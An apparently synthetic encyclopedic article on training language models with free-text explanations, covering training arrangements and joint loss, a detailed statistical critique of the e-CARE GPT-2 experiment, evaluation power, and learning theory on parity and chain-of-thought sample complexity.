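# Training reasoning models on free-text explanations: effects on accuracy and stability

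## What it means to train a model on explanations

To train a language model on explanations, a developer gives it practice questions with the right answers and, for each answer, a sentence or two of ordinary prose explaining why it is right. The common alternative, label-only training, supplies only the questions and answers. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) lists work on the idea going back to 2004. Hartmann and Sonntag write that a model trained this way might need fewer examples and might learn the features that matter instead of accidental patterns in the data. In other words, researchers hope for a more accurate and more stable model.

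*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2022) defines an explanation as what a person would write when asked why an input has its label. A free-text explanation gives this answer in sentences. Some datasets instead use highlights, which only mark the important words in the input and so cannot add facts that the input lacks.

### The copper block

Du, Ding and colleagues (2022) collected a dataset of causal questions in *e-CARE*. In one question, Tom holds a copper block in his hand and heats it on a fire, and the task is to choose the more plausible of two effects: his fingers feel burnt immediately, or the copper block stays the same. The right answer is the burnt fingers, and the explanation reads "Copper is a good thermal conductor."

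In label-only training, the model reads the situation and scores the two options. The training program compares the scores with the right answer and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the correct option, burnt fingers, scores higher next time. This signal contains nothing about heat conduction, so the score may rise because the model has connected copper with heat or because sentences about fire often occur near sentences about burns. The training program doesn't distinguish between the two.

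If training includes the explanation, the model must also assign high probability to the words "copper is a good thermal conductor" when it receives this question. That is easier for a model that internally represents how copper conducts heat, and the hope is that the answer will then draw on the same representation. But Hase and Bansal point out that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without this skill affecting its answers.

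### Four arrangements

There are four common ways to combine the explanation with the answer. The table shows each one applied to the copper question, with label-only training as the baseline.

| Arrangement | What the model receives | What it learns to write | Extra cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | Question | "Burnt fingers" | None |
| Auxiliary target | Question, with a marker that requests either the answer or the explanation | "Burnt fingers" or "Copper is a good thermal conductor", as the marker requests | None |
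| Explain-then-answer | Question | "Copper is a good thermal conductor. Burnt fingers" | The full explanation, before every answer |
| Answer-then-explain | Question | "Burnt fingers. Copper is a good thermal conductor" | None, if the output stops after the answer |
| Explanation as input | Question and explanation | "Burnt fingers" | A person or another model must explain every new question |

An auxiliary target is text that the model learns to produce in addition to the answer and need not produce when someone uses it. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, put a short prefix before each question to select the answer or the explanation, and *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) does the same with the commands "ANSWER" and "EXPLAIN". Training then minimises a weighted sum of two errors, the joint loss:

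L = (1 − λ)·L_answer + λ·L_explanation

Each term is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text, usually averaged over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so it falls as that probability rises. The coefficient λ, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between the two goals. At λ = 0 the model trains only on labels, and at λ = 1 it trains only on explanations. Du and colleagues set λ to 0.1. Hsieh and colleagues write the loss as L_answer + λ·L_explanation, which differs only in overall scale once λ is converted. A λ of 0.1 in the first form corresponds to one ninth in the second.

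Even when λ is small, the explanation can contribute more to the total loss than the answer does. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, for a loss of about 0.22. Its average loss on the words of the explanation is 2.5, which is higher because there are many ways to phrase a sentence. With λ = 0.1, the answer contributes 0.20 to the total and the explanation contributes 0.25.

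In the explain-then-answer arrangement, the explanation can affect the answer directly, since a language model writes one token at a time and each token depends on those before it. Writing the explanation first takes extra time and computation on every question, and it creates a mismatch between training and use. Su, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this mismatch in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*. They trained models to predict dementia from health records, using explanations that another model had written knowing the correct outcome. In use, the trained model must write its explanation without knowing the outcome, then base its prediction on that text, which may be wrong. Hartmann and Sonntag also describe a stricter version, in which the model predicts the answer from the explanation alone. Its inventors wanted a more interpretable model, not a more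 accurate one.

If the order is reversed so that the model answers first, the answer no longer depends on the explanation the model writes, and explanations can affect it only through how training on them changed the weights. Researchers can also build both orders from the same text, so that any difference in accuracy must come from the order. Su and colleagues did this, and *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) does it for questions about images.

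Supplying the explanation as input takes the most computation once the model is deployed. Hsieh and colleagues rejected this approach because a large model would have to write an explanation for every new question, and they wanted to do without the large model. One alternative, which Hase and Bansal favour, is to retrieve stored explanations from the training set. Another is to supply explanations only during training. *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a toxic-message classifier that trains on messages with explanations but classifies new messages without them. The paper acknowledges that the classifier's inputs in deployment therefore differ from those it was trained on. Also, if the writer of an explanation knew the answer, the explanation may reveal it, and the model may learn to copy the answer instead of solving the problem.

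Names vary across the literature. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) speaks of explain-then-predict, predict-then-explain and joint architectures.

### General statements, single cases, and who writes them

A conceptual explanation accounts for many cases. Du and colleagues attach one, "Copper is a good thermal conductor," to a question about a computer that disperses heat badly, where the right answer is that the designers add copper tubes. Hartmann and Sonntag reproduce a narrower example from another dataset. The text describes a blond child kneeling on a couch, the claim to check is that the child has brown hair, and the explanation reads "The child would not have brown hair if he/she was blond." This comments on one case and offers little help with the next question. The distinction between the two kinds of explanation is not sharp, though. In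 a third dataset, the explanation for a question about a punctured basketball is that air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it, which is about as general as the sentence on copper.

Explanations also differ in who wrote them. People take a long time to write them. Hartmann and Sonntag cite a study in which highlighting the relevant words doubled the annotators' time per document. They suspect that writing sentences takes even longer, but found no measurements. They add that a person can know the right answer without being able to explain it. Models can write explanations quickly, and developers obtain them in two main ways. Some show the model the correct answer and ask it for a justification, as Su and colleagues did. Others have the model solve the question unaided and keep the text only if its final answer is right. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource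 Language*, typically kept 60 to 95 percent of the generated texts with this kind of filter.

### Supervised fine-tuning, reasoning traces and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of an existing model to imitate example outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the mechanics. SFT uses the same next-token prediction loss that produced the original model, but developers usually compute it only on the response tokens. Training typically takes one or two passes over the data. For a model that writes its answers, training on labels alone is SFT with very short responses. Adding an explanation lengthens the response, so the model has many more tokens to learn from for each question.

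A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text, which can run to thousands of tokens, that a model writes on the way to an answer. Since OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, "reasoning model" has meant a language model trained to write such a trace before it answers. Earlier work uses the term for any model trained on a reasoning task, and Du and colleagues apply it to models that write no trace. An explanation justifies a conclusion already reached, whereas in a trace the model may try an idea, find a flaw in it and turn back. Kirouane and Petrocheilos scored texts from 0 to 1 for signs of this process, giving the most weight to backtracking. Human-written justifications of commonsense answers, translated into Greek, scored 0.27, while traces that a model wrote for the same questions scored 0.68.

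Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without written explanations. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. In Lambert's example, the problem is to sum all primes below 20, and the program extracts the final answer from each attempt, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely, along with whatever reasoning led to them, though the reasoning itself is not graded. If the attempts at a problem all fail or all succeed, the model has no contrast to learn from, and Lambert reports that many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 percent of the time. Written solutions may help with the problems that a model never solves.

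Work on RLVR often reports pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts, pass@1 is 2 percent, but pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model succeeds, while pass@k at large k is a rough measure of what it can solve at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RLVR mostly made models better at finding solutions already within their reach, since the untrained models overtook the trained ones at large k. But in *AuXSpec* (2026), on a test of writing formal program specifications, the model with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its SFT starting point at every k, scoring 96.3 percent against 85.7 at k = 256. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity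 in LLMs* (2026) also reports gains at both k = 1 and k = 256, with a teacher's guidance on the problems at the edge of the model's ability. Results at large k need particular caution in mathematics, because a model given many samples may reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

### Stability and calibration

Writers on this subject use "stability" for four different measurements.

One measure of stability is how much scores vary between training runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 from three such runs.

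Another measure is how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses under attack. The tester makes a small change to the input, chosen to cause errors. Du and colleagues changed the lists of numbers that represent each word inside the model.

Reliance on misleading cues is a separate property. A misleading cue correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on why it is right. For example, if test writers made the wrong options by inserting "not" into the right ones, a model could score well by avoiding options that contain "not". Researchers can measure this reliance by testing accuracy on questions where the cue is missing or points to a wrong answer.

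The last is survival of later training, meaning how much of a learned behaviour remains after the model trains on something else. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used SFT to make a model reason in Greek, then applied RLVR without rewarding the choice of language. The model kept reasoning in Greek, with 98.2 percent fidelity to the language.

A good result on one of these is weak evidence of a good result on the others. For example, a model that learns the "not" trick with every seed will vary very little between seeds but still rely heavily on a cue.

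Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model can become more accurate and worse calibrated at the same time. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch, and a lower value means better calibration. To compute it, a tester groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. If a model is 90 percent confident in a group of answers and gets 70 percent of them right, that group has a gap of 20 points.

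### What a fair comparison needs

Both models should start from the same weights, see the same questions and train for the same number of steps (updates of the weights). If each question yields one answer example and one explanation example, one pass over the data takes twice as many steps as training on answers alone at the same batch size, and part of any gain may be due to longer training.

The comparison also needs several seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 (a standard deviation of about 3.6 points) over five seeds on COPA, a small test of causal reasoning. Many of the gains claimed for explanations are smaller than that. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their own three runs, and calculated that reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 seeds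 for each method, and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. These figures are rough, because they rest on only three runs, one of which collapsed, but they suggest that detecting such differences takes many more runs than three. Lambert notes that developers run several seeds and keep the strongest model, which is sensible for a product. In an experiment, however, comparing the best of five runs with explanations to a single run without them would unfairly favor explanations.

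Finally, the test set must be large enough for the difference in question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a test as a random draw from all the questions that the test might have contained. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is then

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model answers 80 percent of 500 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points, and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 times that on either side, from 76.5 to 83.5 percent. The standard error of the difference between two such models is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, so a gain of less than 5 points could easily be chance. With 5,000 questions, that threshold falls to about 1.6 points.

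When both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends computing the difference in their scores question by question. This makes the comparison more precise because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and the shared difficulty cancels out. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold in the 500-question example drops from 5 points to 3.5. Related questions increase the standard error. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, and the same problem can arise in any test where several questions depend on a single fact about copper. None of these formulas includes the variation between seeds, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos found to be roughly twice as large as the sampling error on their 1,000 questions.

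## The e-CARE experiment on conceptual explanations

The copper question comes from e-CARE, a dataset that Du and colleagues built to test whether general explanations help a model reason about causes and effects. They trained one copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on labels alone and another on labels and explanations together. They reported that the second was more accurate and more stable. However, the gains were small, and the explanations were not the only difference between the two models' training.

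### Building the dataset

In earlier datasets, each explanation fit one particular question. Du and colleagues wanted explanations that covered several cases, so they collected the explanations first and the questions afterwards. They started from GenericsKB, a public collection of general statements such as "Trees remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere." They kept the statements with quality scores in the top 1 percent, then dropped any that had more than 20 words, contained a connective, described a named entity or only placed one thing in a category (a monkey is a mammal). This left 19,746 statements.

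Between one and three annotators received each statement and tried to write a cause and an effect that it explains. For "Oncologists specialize in the treatment of cancer," the cause could be that Jerry suffered from cancer and the effect that he consulted many oncologists. Annotators could decline, and Du and colleagues discarded a statement if three people could not write a pair for it. Each question asked for either the cause or the effect, chosen at random. The annotator who had written the pair then wrote a wrong option, or distractor. The instructions ruled out distractors that might also be true, such as Jerry consulting traditional herbalists, and distractors that only negate the right option.

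The resulting dataset has 21,324 questions and 13,048 unique explanations, or about 1.6 questions per explanation. Du and colleagues used 14,928 questions for training, 2,132 for development and 4,264 for testing. At least 1,257 of the 3,814 explanations for test questions also explain a training question, because the training questions use 10,491 of the 13,048 and leave at most 2,557 that occur only elsewhere. A conceptual explanation should help most on test questions that share an explanation with a training question, since a model that learned about copper and heat from the burnt fingers could apply it to the computer with copper tubes. Du and colleagues did not report accuracy on these questions separately, so the published results don't show whether the gain came from them.

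People who write wrong options tend to leave accidental cues in them. To remove these cues, Du and colleagues used adversarial filtering, which replaces wrong options that a model can rule out too easily. In each of 25 rounds, they split the data at random, trained RoBERTa, another language model from 2019, on one part, and applied it to the other. For every question in the second part, they sampled 20 wrong options from elsewhere in the dataset and picked the one that RoBERTa was least able to distinguish from the right answer. They replaced the old wrong option with this one with a probability that fell from about 1 in the early rounds to about 0.2 in the late ones.

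e-CARE also reports a check in which models were trained to choose between the two options without seeing the premise. GPT-2 scored 56.30 percent on the test set, RoBERTa 56.42 and BERT (a Google model that scores text but does not write it) 54.45, compared with about 50 for guessing. Filtering had left only a weak cue in the options, though 6 points above chance is far too large a gap to be sampling error on 4,264 questions.

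This check cannot detect cues that depend on how well an option matches the premise. Replacement distractors come from other questions, so they often concern an unrelated subject. In one training question, the premise is that shamans are about to start their sacred ceremonies. The correct effect is that they moved to a cave, and the distractor is that they disappear after eating a dead body. A model could reject the distractor as off topic without knowing anything about shamans and caves.

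Du and colleagues also had people check samples of 200. Annotators answered 92 percent of the questions correctly, and volunteers accepted 89.5 percent of the explanations. Some bad explanations come from annotators misreading the general statement. In one training question, many pupils join a class and the class grows. The explanation given is "Pupils change size," which is presumably about eyes.

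### Joint training of GPT-2

The label-only model scores the plausibility of the premise paired with each option and chooses the option with the higher score. The joint model does the same, but also learns to write the explanation from its internal representation of the higher-scoring pairing. Writing the explanation is an auxiliary target with λ = 0.1.

Under this design, whenever the joint model picks the wrong option during training, it must learn to write the correct explanation from that option, such as "Copper is a good thermal conductor" from a claim that the heated block stayed the same. This should happen for about half the questions at the start of training, when the model is guessing.

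| Measure on the test set | Label-only GPT-2 | Explanation-only GPT-2 | Joint GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 69.51 | – | 71.06 | 92.00 |
| Accuracy lost under attack (points) | 6.40 | – | 5.49 | – |
| Explanations that raters accepted (%) | – | 20.0 | 26.5 | 89.5 |
| BLEU (overlap with the reference wording) | – | 32.04 | 34.83 | 35.51 |
| ROUGE-L (overlap with the reference wording) | – | 31.47 | 34.22 | 33.46 |

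Accuracy rose by 1.55 points. The choice of model mattered more, since BERT reached 75.38 percent with labels alone. Some later models have scored higher than both without fine-tuning on the dataset. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models released by 2024 on e-CARE questions and measured 68.4 percent for Llama 2 7B, 77.8 for Llama 3 8B, 81.4 for GPT-3.5 and 86.1 for Claude 3 Opus. Prompting these models to reason in writing before answering changed their scores by at most 1.3 points and sometimes lowered them. Chi and colleagues note that the statements behind e-CARE, public since 2020, were probably in the models' training data, so part of this progress may be recall.

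Stability here refers to loss of accuracy under attack, one of the four senses of the word. For each input, the attack finds the small shift in the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the words) that would most increase the model's error, and applies it. The label-only model's accuracy fell from 69.51 to 63.11 percent, and the joint model's fell from 71.06 to 65.57 percent.

Du and colleagues gave the models the correct cause and effect to explain, and asked three workers to judge 200 explanations from each model. Joint training raised the share that the workers accepted from 20.0 to 26.5 percent, so they still rejected nearly three quarters. In one example, a doctor tells Tom to eat foods containing vitamin C to prevent cancer, and GPT-2's explanation is "Vitamin C is a naturally occurring amino acid found in many foods." Vitamin C is not an amino acid, and even if it were,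 that would not explain the advice. A model that writes such sentences has learned the form of a conceptual explanation much better than its content. *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (2023) reports human ratings for newer models on the same task, using 100 e-CARE explanations from each of four OpenAI models.

### The CEQ score

BLEU and ROUGE-L measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. They are poor guides to whether an explanation is right. On ROUGE-L the joint model even outscored people, whose explanations the raters accepted more than three times as often. Du and colleagues proposed an alternative, the Causal Explanation Quality (CEQ) score, which is supposed to measure how much an explanation strengthens the apparent link between a cause C and an effect E. If X is the explanation and cs is causal strength, then

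CEQ = cs(C, E | X) − cs(C, E)

To compute the strength with the explanation, they attach X to the cause, then to the effect, and take the higher result:

cs(C, E | X) = max[cs(C + X, E), cs(C, E + X)]

The strength of a pair of sentences comes from the strengths of all pairs of words, one from each sentence:

cs(C, E) = Σ cs(wᵢ, wⱼ) / (N_C + N_E)

N_C and N_E are the numbers of words in the two sentences. The strength of a pair of words depends on how often they occur, together and separately, in a large body of text:

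cs(wᵢ, wⱼ) = Count(wᵢ, wⱼ) / (Count(wᵢ) · Count(wⱼ)^0.66)

These formulas don't represent what a sentence asserts. Length alone also raises the score. Suppose the cause and the effect have ten words each, and every pair of words has the same strength s. The sum has 100 terms and the divisor is 20, so the causal strength is 5s. If a six-word explanation with the same average strength is added to the cause, the sum has 160 terms, the divisor is 26, and the causal strength rises to about 6.2s. It would rise as long as the new pairs were more than half as strong as the old ones. A sentence can therefore get a positive CEQ score while contradicting the causal link it is supposed to explain.

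*Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (Cui, Milikic and colleagues, 2024) later found this behaviour in a test. It collected pairs of causes and effects, each with one statement that strengthens the link and one that weakens it. For the claim that an earthquake led to a country's economic decline, a strengthening statement is that reconstruction requires a lot of money, and a weakening one is that neighbouring countries later sent enough support. CEQ rated 83.1 percent of the strengthening statements as strengthening, but it also rated 82.5 percent of the weakening ones as strengthening. The causal strength measure used in CEQ was only a little better than guessing at telling true cause-effect pairs from false ones in COPA, with 57.8 percent accuracy against 50 percent for guessing.

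Du and colleagues report a correlation of 0.247 between CEQ and human judgments of the explanations, compared with 0.032 for BLEU and 0.021 for ROUGE-L. They call the coefficient Spearman's in one place and Pearson's in another. If it is Pearson's, CEQ accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the judgments. Their p-value of 0.013 corresponds to a sample of about 100 explanations, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.42 for the correlation. So CEQ probably tracks human judgments better than word-overlap metrics do, but the correlation is too weak for ranking models.

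The published CEQ values also conflict. Du and colleagues give the explanation-only GPT-2 a CEQ of 0.105 in one table and 0.035 in another, although both tables report the same BLEU, ROUGE-L and human ratings for it. The joint model's CEQ is 0.042, which is better than 0.035 but much worse than 0.105. So the human ratings are the only usable evidence on whether the joint model's explanations improved.

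### Could the gain be chance?

The accuracy gain of 1.55 points comes from 66 more correct answers on the 4,264 test questions (3,030 instead of 2,964). Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.705² + 0.695²), or about 0.99 points. The gain is then about 1.6 standard errors, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 3.5. Clustering questions by shared explanation hardly changes this, because the test set has only about 1.1 questions per explanation.

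Both models answered the same questions, however, so the paired comparison that Miller recommends would be more precise. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe the standard version for right-or-wrong answers, McNemar's test. It uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If b counts those that only the joint model answered correctly and c those that only the label-only model did, the test statistic is

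χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b − c is 66, and the result is significant at the 5 percent level if χ² exceeds 3.84. That requires b + c to be below about 1,134, so the questions that exactly one model got right must make up less than 27 percent of the test. For two unrelated models with these accuracies, that share would be about 42 percent. Two copies of GPT-2 that start from the same weights and learn from the same questions should differ less often, so the gain might well be significant in a paired test. But Du and colleagues published only totals and keep the test answers private. Other researchers can submit predictions and receive a score, but they cannot count b and c for the two original models.

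An experiment of this size could easily miss the gain even if it is real. If the true gain were 1.55 points and the models differed on a quarter of the questions, a paired test would find a significant difference only about half the time. Card and colleagues found the same weakness across research on language processing. Most of the papers they surveyed reported no significance test on their test sets, and they estimated that only 46 percent of the claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate power, usually an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect. They warn that a significant gain found in an underpowered experiment is likely to be an overestimate.

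These calculations account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, which Du and colleagues did not measure. They report one accuracy for each model, with no repeats. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) describes an experiment that separately varied two random choices, the starting weights of the model's final layer and the order of the training examples. Either choice alone moved the scores almost as much as both together, and on some datasets a fraction of the runs scored no better than always guessing the most frequent label. Nobody has published the corresponding figures for GPT-2 on e-CARE. If the standard deviation between seeds were just 1 point, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points from that source alone, close to the whole gain.

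### Unequal training

A more serious problem is that the joint model trained for longer. Du and colleagues used the same learning rate for both models, but trained the label-only model for 3 epochs (passes over the data) with a batch size of 64 and the joint model for 5 epochs with a batch size of 32. With 14,928 training questions, the label-only model received about 700 updates and the joint model about 2,330, or 3.3 times as many. The extra updates gave the joint model more practice at choosing the right option.

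More updates can raise or lower accuracy on new questions. With a low learning rate and only 700 updates, the label-only model was plausibly undertrained, so longer training could account for the entire gain. Training a label-only GPT-2 for 5 epochs at batch size 32 would show whether it does, but Du and colleagues do not report this experiment.

The attack result has the same weakness. Longer training often moves a model's scores for the two options further apart, so a shift of fixed size changes fewer of its choices. The joint model also lost only 0.91 points less than the label-only model, or about 39 questions. If the attack only turns right answers into wrong ones and the models are independent, that is about 1.8 standard errors. Du and colleagues tried one kind of attack and do not give the size of the shift, so it is unclear how the two models would compare under a stronger or weaker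 attack.

The improvement in the explanations is harder to attribute to extra training, because the joint model trained for less time than the explanation-only GPT-2, which went through the data 10 times at the same batch size. The raters accepted 53 of the joint model's 200 explanations and 40 of the explanation-only model's, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors, and the joint model's BLEU and ROUGE-L scores were each nearly 3 points higher. This suggests that learning which effect is right helps a model explain it, though 10 epochs may have been too many for the explanation-only model. Any such benefit comes from training on labels, so it doesn't show that training on explanations improves accuracy.

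The experiment is therefore inconclusive about whether explanations make a model more accurate. It does show that GPT-2 can learn to write explanations as an auxiliary target without a visible loss of accuracy, at least when it also gets more training. The joint model chose the right option for 71 percent of the questions, but the raters accepted only 26.5 percent of its explanations, even when it was given the right option.

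### Transfer to other tests

In a further experiment, Du and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on e-CARE and then on a second dataset, and compared it with a BERT fine-tuned only on the second. With e-CARE training, accuracy rose from 70.4 to 75.4 percent on COPA, from 76.8 to 81.0 on BECauSE (a set of causal statements), and from 52.6 to 56.4 on CommonsenseQA (general knowledge questions). On EventStoryLine, where the task is to find causal links between events in a sentence, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 66.5 to 68.1.

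These gains are larger than the one for GPT-2, but BERT apparently never saw the explanations. In the e-CARE task, it takes a cause and an effect as input and outputs a score, and Du and colleagues describe no step in which it reads or writes an explanation. The gains are therefore evidence for the value of the 14,928 additional causal questions it was trained on. Testing whether explanations add anything outside e-CARE would require fine-tuning the joint and label-only GPT-2 models on the same four datasets, which Du and colleagues do not report doing.

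## Theory and synthetic tasks: when an explanation should help

The e-CARE experiment left open whether explanations improved GPT-2's accuracy. In theoretical work and synthetic tasks, researchers control what each explanation contains, so they can work out when it could help a learner. A label on a two-option question carries at most one bit of information, but an explanation can carry far more. The extra information may let the learner rule out wrong rules with fewer examples. It may also make the right rule easier to find when the examples already determine it. A task may have only one of these benefits.

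### The parity problem

In the bit-subset parity problem, the input is a string of d zeros and ones, and half of the positions count towards the answer. The learner doesn't know which half. The answer is whether the counting positions hold an odd or an even number of ones. Suppose d is 8 and positions 1, 3, 4 and 7 count. In the input 10110001, those positions hold 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is odd. A worked solution would also show the partial results. Positions 1 and 3 hold an even number of ones and positions 4 and 7 hold an odd number, so the total is odd.

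There are only 70 ways to choose four positions from 8 bits, so a learner can try them all, but there are about 601 million ways to choose 16 from 32. Gradient training has to reach the right choice through small improvements, and this task has none. If a model has 15 of the 16 positions right and one wrong, its answer is correct only when the bit it wrongly counts equals the bit it leaves out. That happens half the time, so the model does no better than guessing.

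Partial results remove this obstacle. The 32-bit problem has 15 of them, including the answer. Eight are parities of two input bits, and the other seven (four, then two, then one) each combine two earlier results. To learn the first partial result, the model must find the right pair of input bits among 496. A wrong pair matches the partial result in half of the examples, so the expected number of wrong pairs that still fit all the examples after 20 is about 0.0005.

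Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that a simple recurrent network trained on partial results learns the problem in a number of updates that grows polynomially with d, the number of input bits. With full gradient descent on answers alone, the number of updates grows exponentially. In experiments with Transformers the size of BERT, a model trained with partial results learned the 32-bit problem easily, but one trained without them had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates. When a model did learn, its accuracy rose from chance to above 95 percent almost at once.

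The partial results come first and the answer last, as in the explain-then-answer arrangement. In training, the model receives the correct earlier results, but in use it must rely on its own. Wies and colleagues showed that this reduces accuracy only slightly, since the answer's error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. With 15 steps and an error rate of 1 percent on each, at most 15 percent of the answers are wrong.

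The labels alone contain enough information to solve the problem. Each labelled example is a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns record whether each position counts toward the parity. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) notes that Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, needs only about d examples. The difficulty lies in how neural networks train, though Wies and colleagues acknowledge that the negative result does not cover stochastic gradient descent from specially constructed starting weights.

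Later work extended the positive results. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) proves an exponential reduction in the number of examples for Transformers trained on small batches, and *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable bound for parity over all the input bits. Wies and colleagues also generalised their result to every function computable in polynomial time, but the training data must then include the output of every logic gate in a circuit for that function. They left open whether a small, fixed number of partial results would be enough, which is much closer to the case of a one-sentence explanation.

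### How many examples the steps save

The general theory concerns how many examples a learner needs to get its error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) model a language model as a fixed function that reads a string and outputs the next token. Applying the function T times produces a trace, and the last token is the answer. The learner sees either the answers or the full traces, but its test score depends only on the answers. They assume that a single function from a known class produced all the training data without error.

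The bounds depend on the class's VC dimension V, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. If the learner sees only answers, a sufficient number of examples is

m = O((T · V · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε)

If it sees the full traces, this falls to

m = O((V · log T · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε)

For traces of 1,000 tokens, making the traces visible reduces a factor of 1,000 in the sample size to about 7. With m visible traces of T tokens, the learner knows the mT strings to which the true function was applied, and needs to consider only how the candidate functions differ on those strings. When the traces are hidden, each input could have led to any of up to 2^T continuations, so the learner must consider up to m · 2^T strings. The number of distinguishable candidates is at most roughly the number of strings raised to the power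 V, and the sample size grows with the logarithm of that number. The trace length therefore contributes a factor proportional to T when the traces are hidden, but only to log T when they are visible.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, later removed the remaining log T. For any class of finite VC dimension, the number of traces needed does not depend on their length, though the constant in their bound can be much larger than V. They also proved that with answers alone, the number of examples needed can grow at almost any rate between constant and proportional to T, depending on the class. Long reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that traces are valuable, because for some tasks the answers to long problems are nearly as informative as the answers to short ones. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) continues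 work on finding the exact number of traces needed and simple algorithms that achieve it.

For a finite class F, Joshi and colleagues have the same bound with and without traces:

m ≤ (2/ε) · (log|F| + log(1/δ))

The 32-bit parity problem has 601 million candidate rules, so about 460 examples suffice for 90 percent accuracy with 95 percent confidence. In such cases, traces reduce the computing time needed for learning. Joshi and colleagues prove this for functions that compute each new bit from a weighted sum of the last d bits. A learner given traces can find suitable weights quickly by linear programming. No algorithm can learn the task in polynomial time from answers alone, assuming a standard conjecture that certain circuits are hard to learn. They call this gap perhaps the biggest advantage of training on traces.

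### How much an explanation reveals about the answer

The bounds of Joshi and colleagues treat an error in any step like an error in the answer. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, separate the two, and so can measure what a given kind of explanation is worth. They consider every rule h whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs, and ask how often h would still produce both the correct steps and the correct answer. The CoT information is

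I(ε) = min over such h of −log P(h matches the true rule in both steps and answer)

For a finite class H of rules, a sufficient number of examples is then

m = (log|H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

The label-only bound has ε in place of I(ε). Suppose a wrong rule gives wrong answers on 1 percent of inputs but wrong steps on half of all inputs. After 100 examples without steps, there is still a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the rule fits every example. With steps, the chance falls to 0.1 percent after 10 examples. A model that answers the copper question only by connecting fire with burns may be using such a rule.

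I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so explanations cannot hurt if some rule in the class produces all the steps and answers correctly. However, they may not reduce the number of training examples needed. In the parity problem, a wrong rule might replace one counting position with its neighbour. Whenever this changes a partial result, it also changes the answer, so checking the partial results reveals no errors beyond those found by checking the answer, and their value in this problem is entirely computational.

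Explanations also don't help if a model can combine any way of explaining with any way of answering, because a correct explanation then rules out no wrong answers. This is the formal version of Hase and Bansal's worry that learning to explain might not affect a model's answers.

Altabaa and colleagues checked their predictions in simulations with small classes. One class contained finite automata, simple machines that read a string symbol by symbol, moving between states, and then accept or reject it. The steps were the states visited. For strings of 10 symbols, the researchers predicted that steps would cut the number of examples needed about 600-fold, and they measured a reduction of between 100- and 1,000-fold. For a class of repeated weighted sums like that of Joshi and colleagues, they predicted a 6-fold reduction and measured one of about 5-fold. The value of a trace therefore varies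 greatly between tasks. Seeing only the beginning of each state sequence gave the simulated learner most of the information. But this learner chose at random among all rules that fit the data, which is feasible only for tiny classes and is not how neural networks train.

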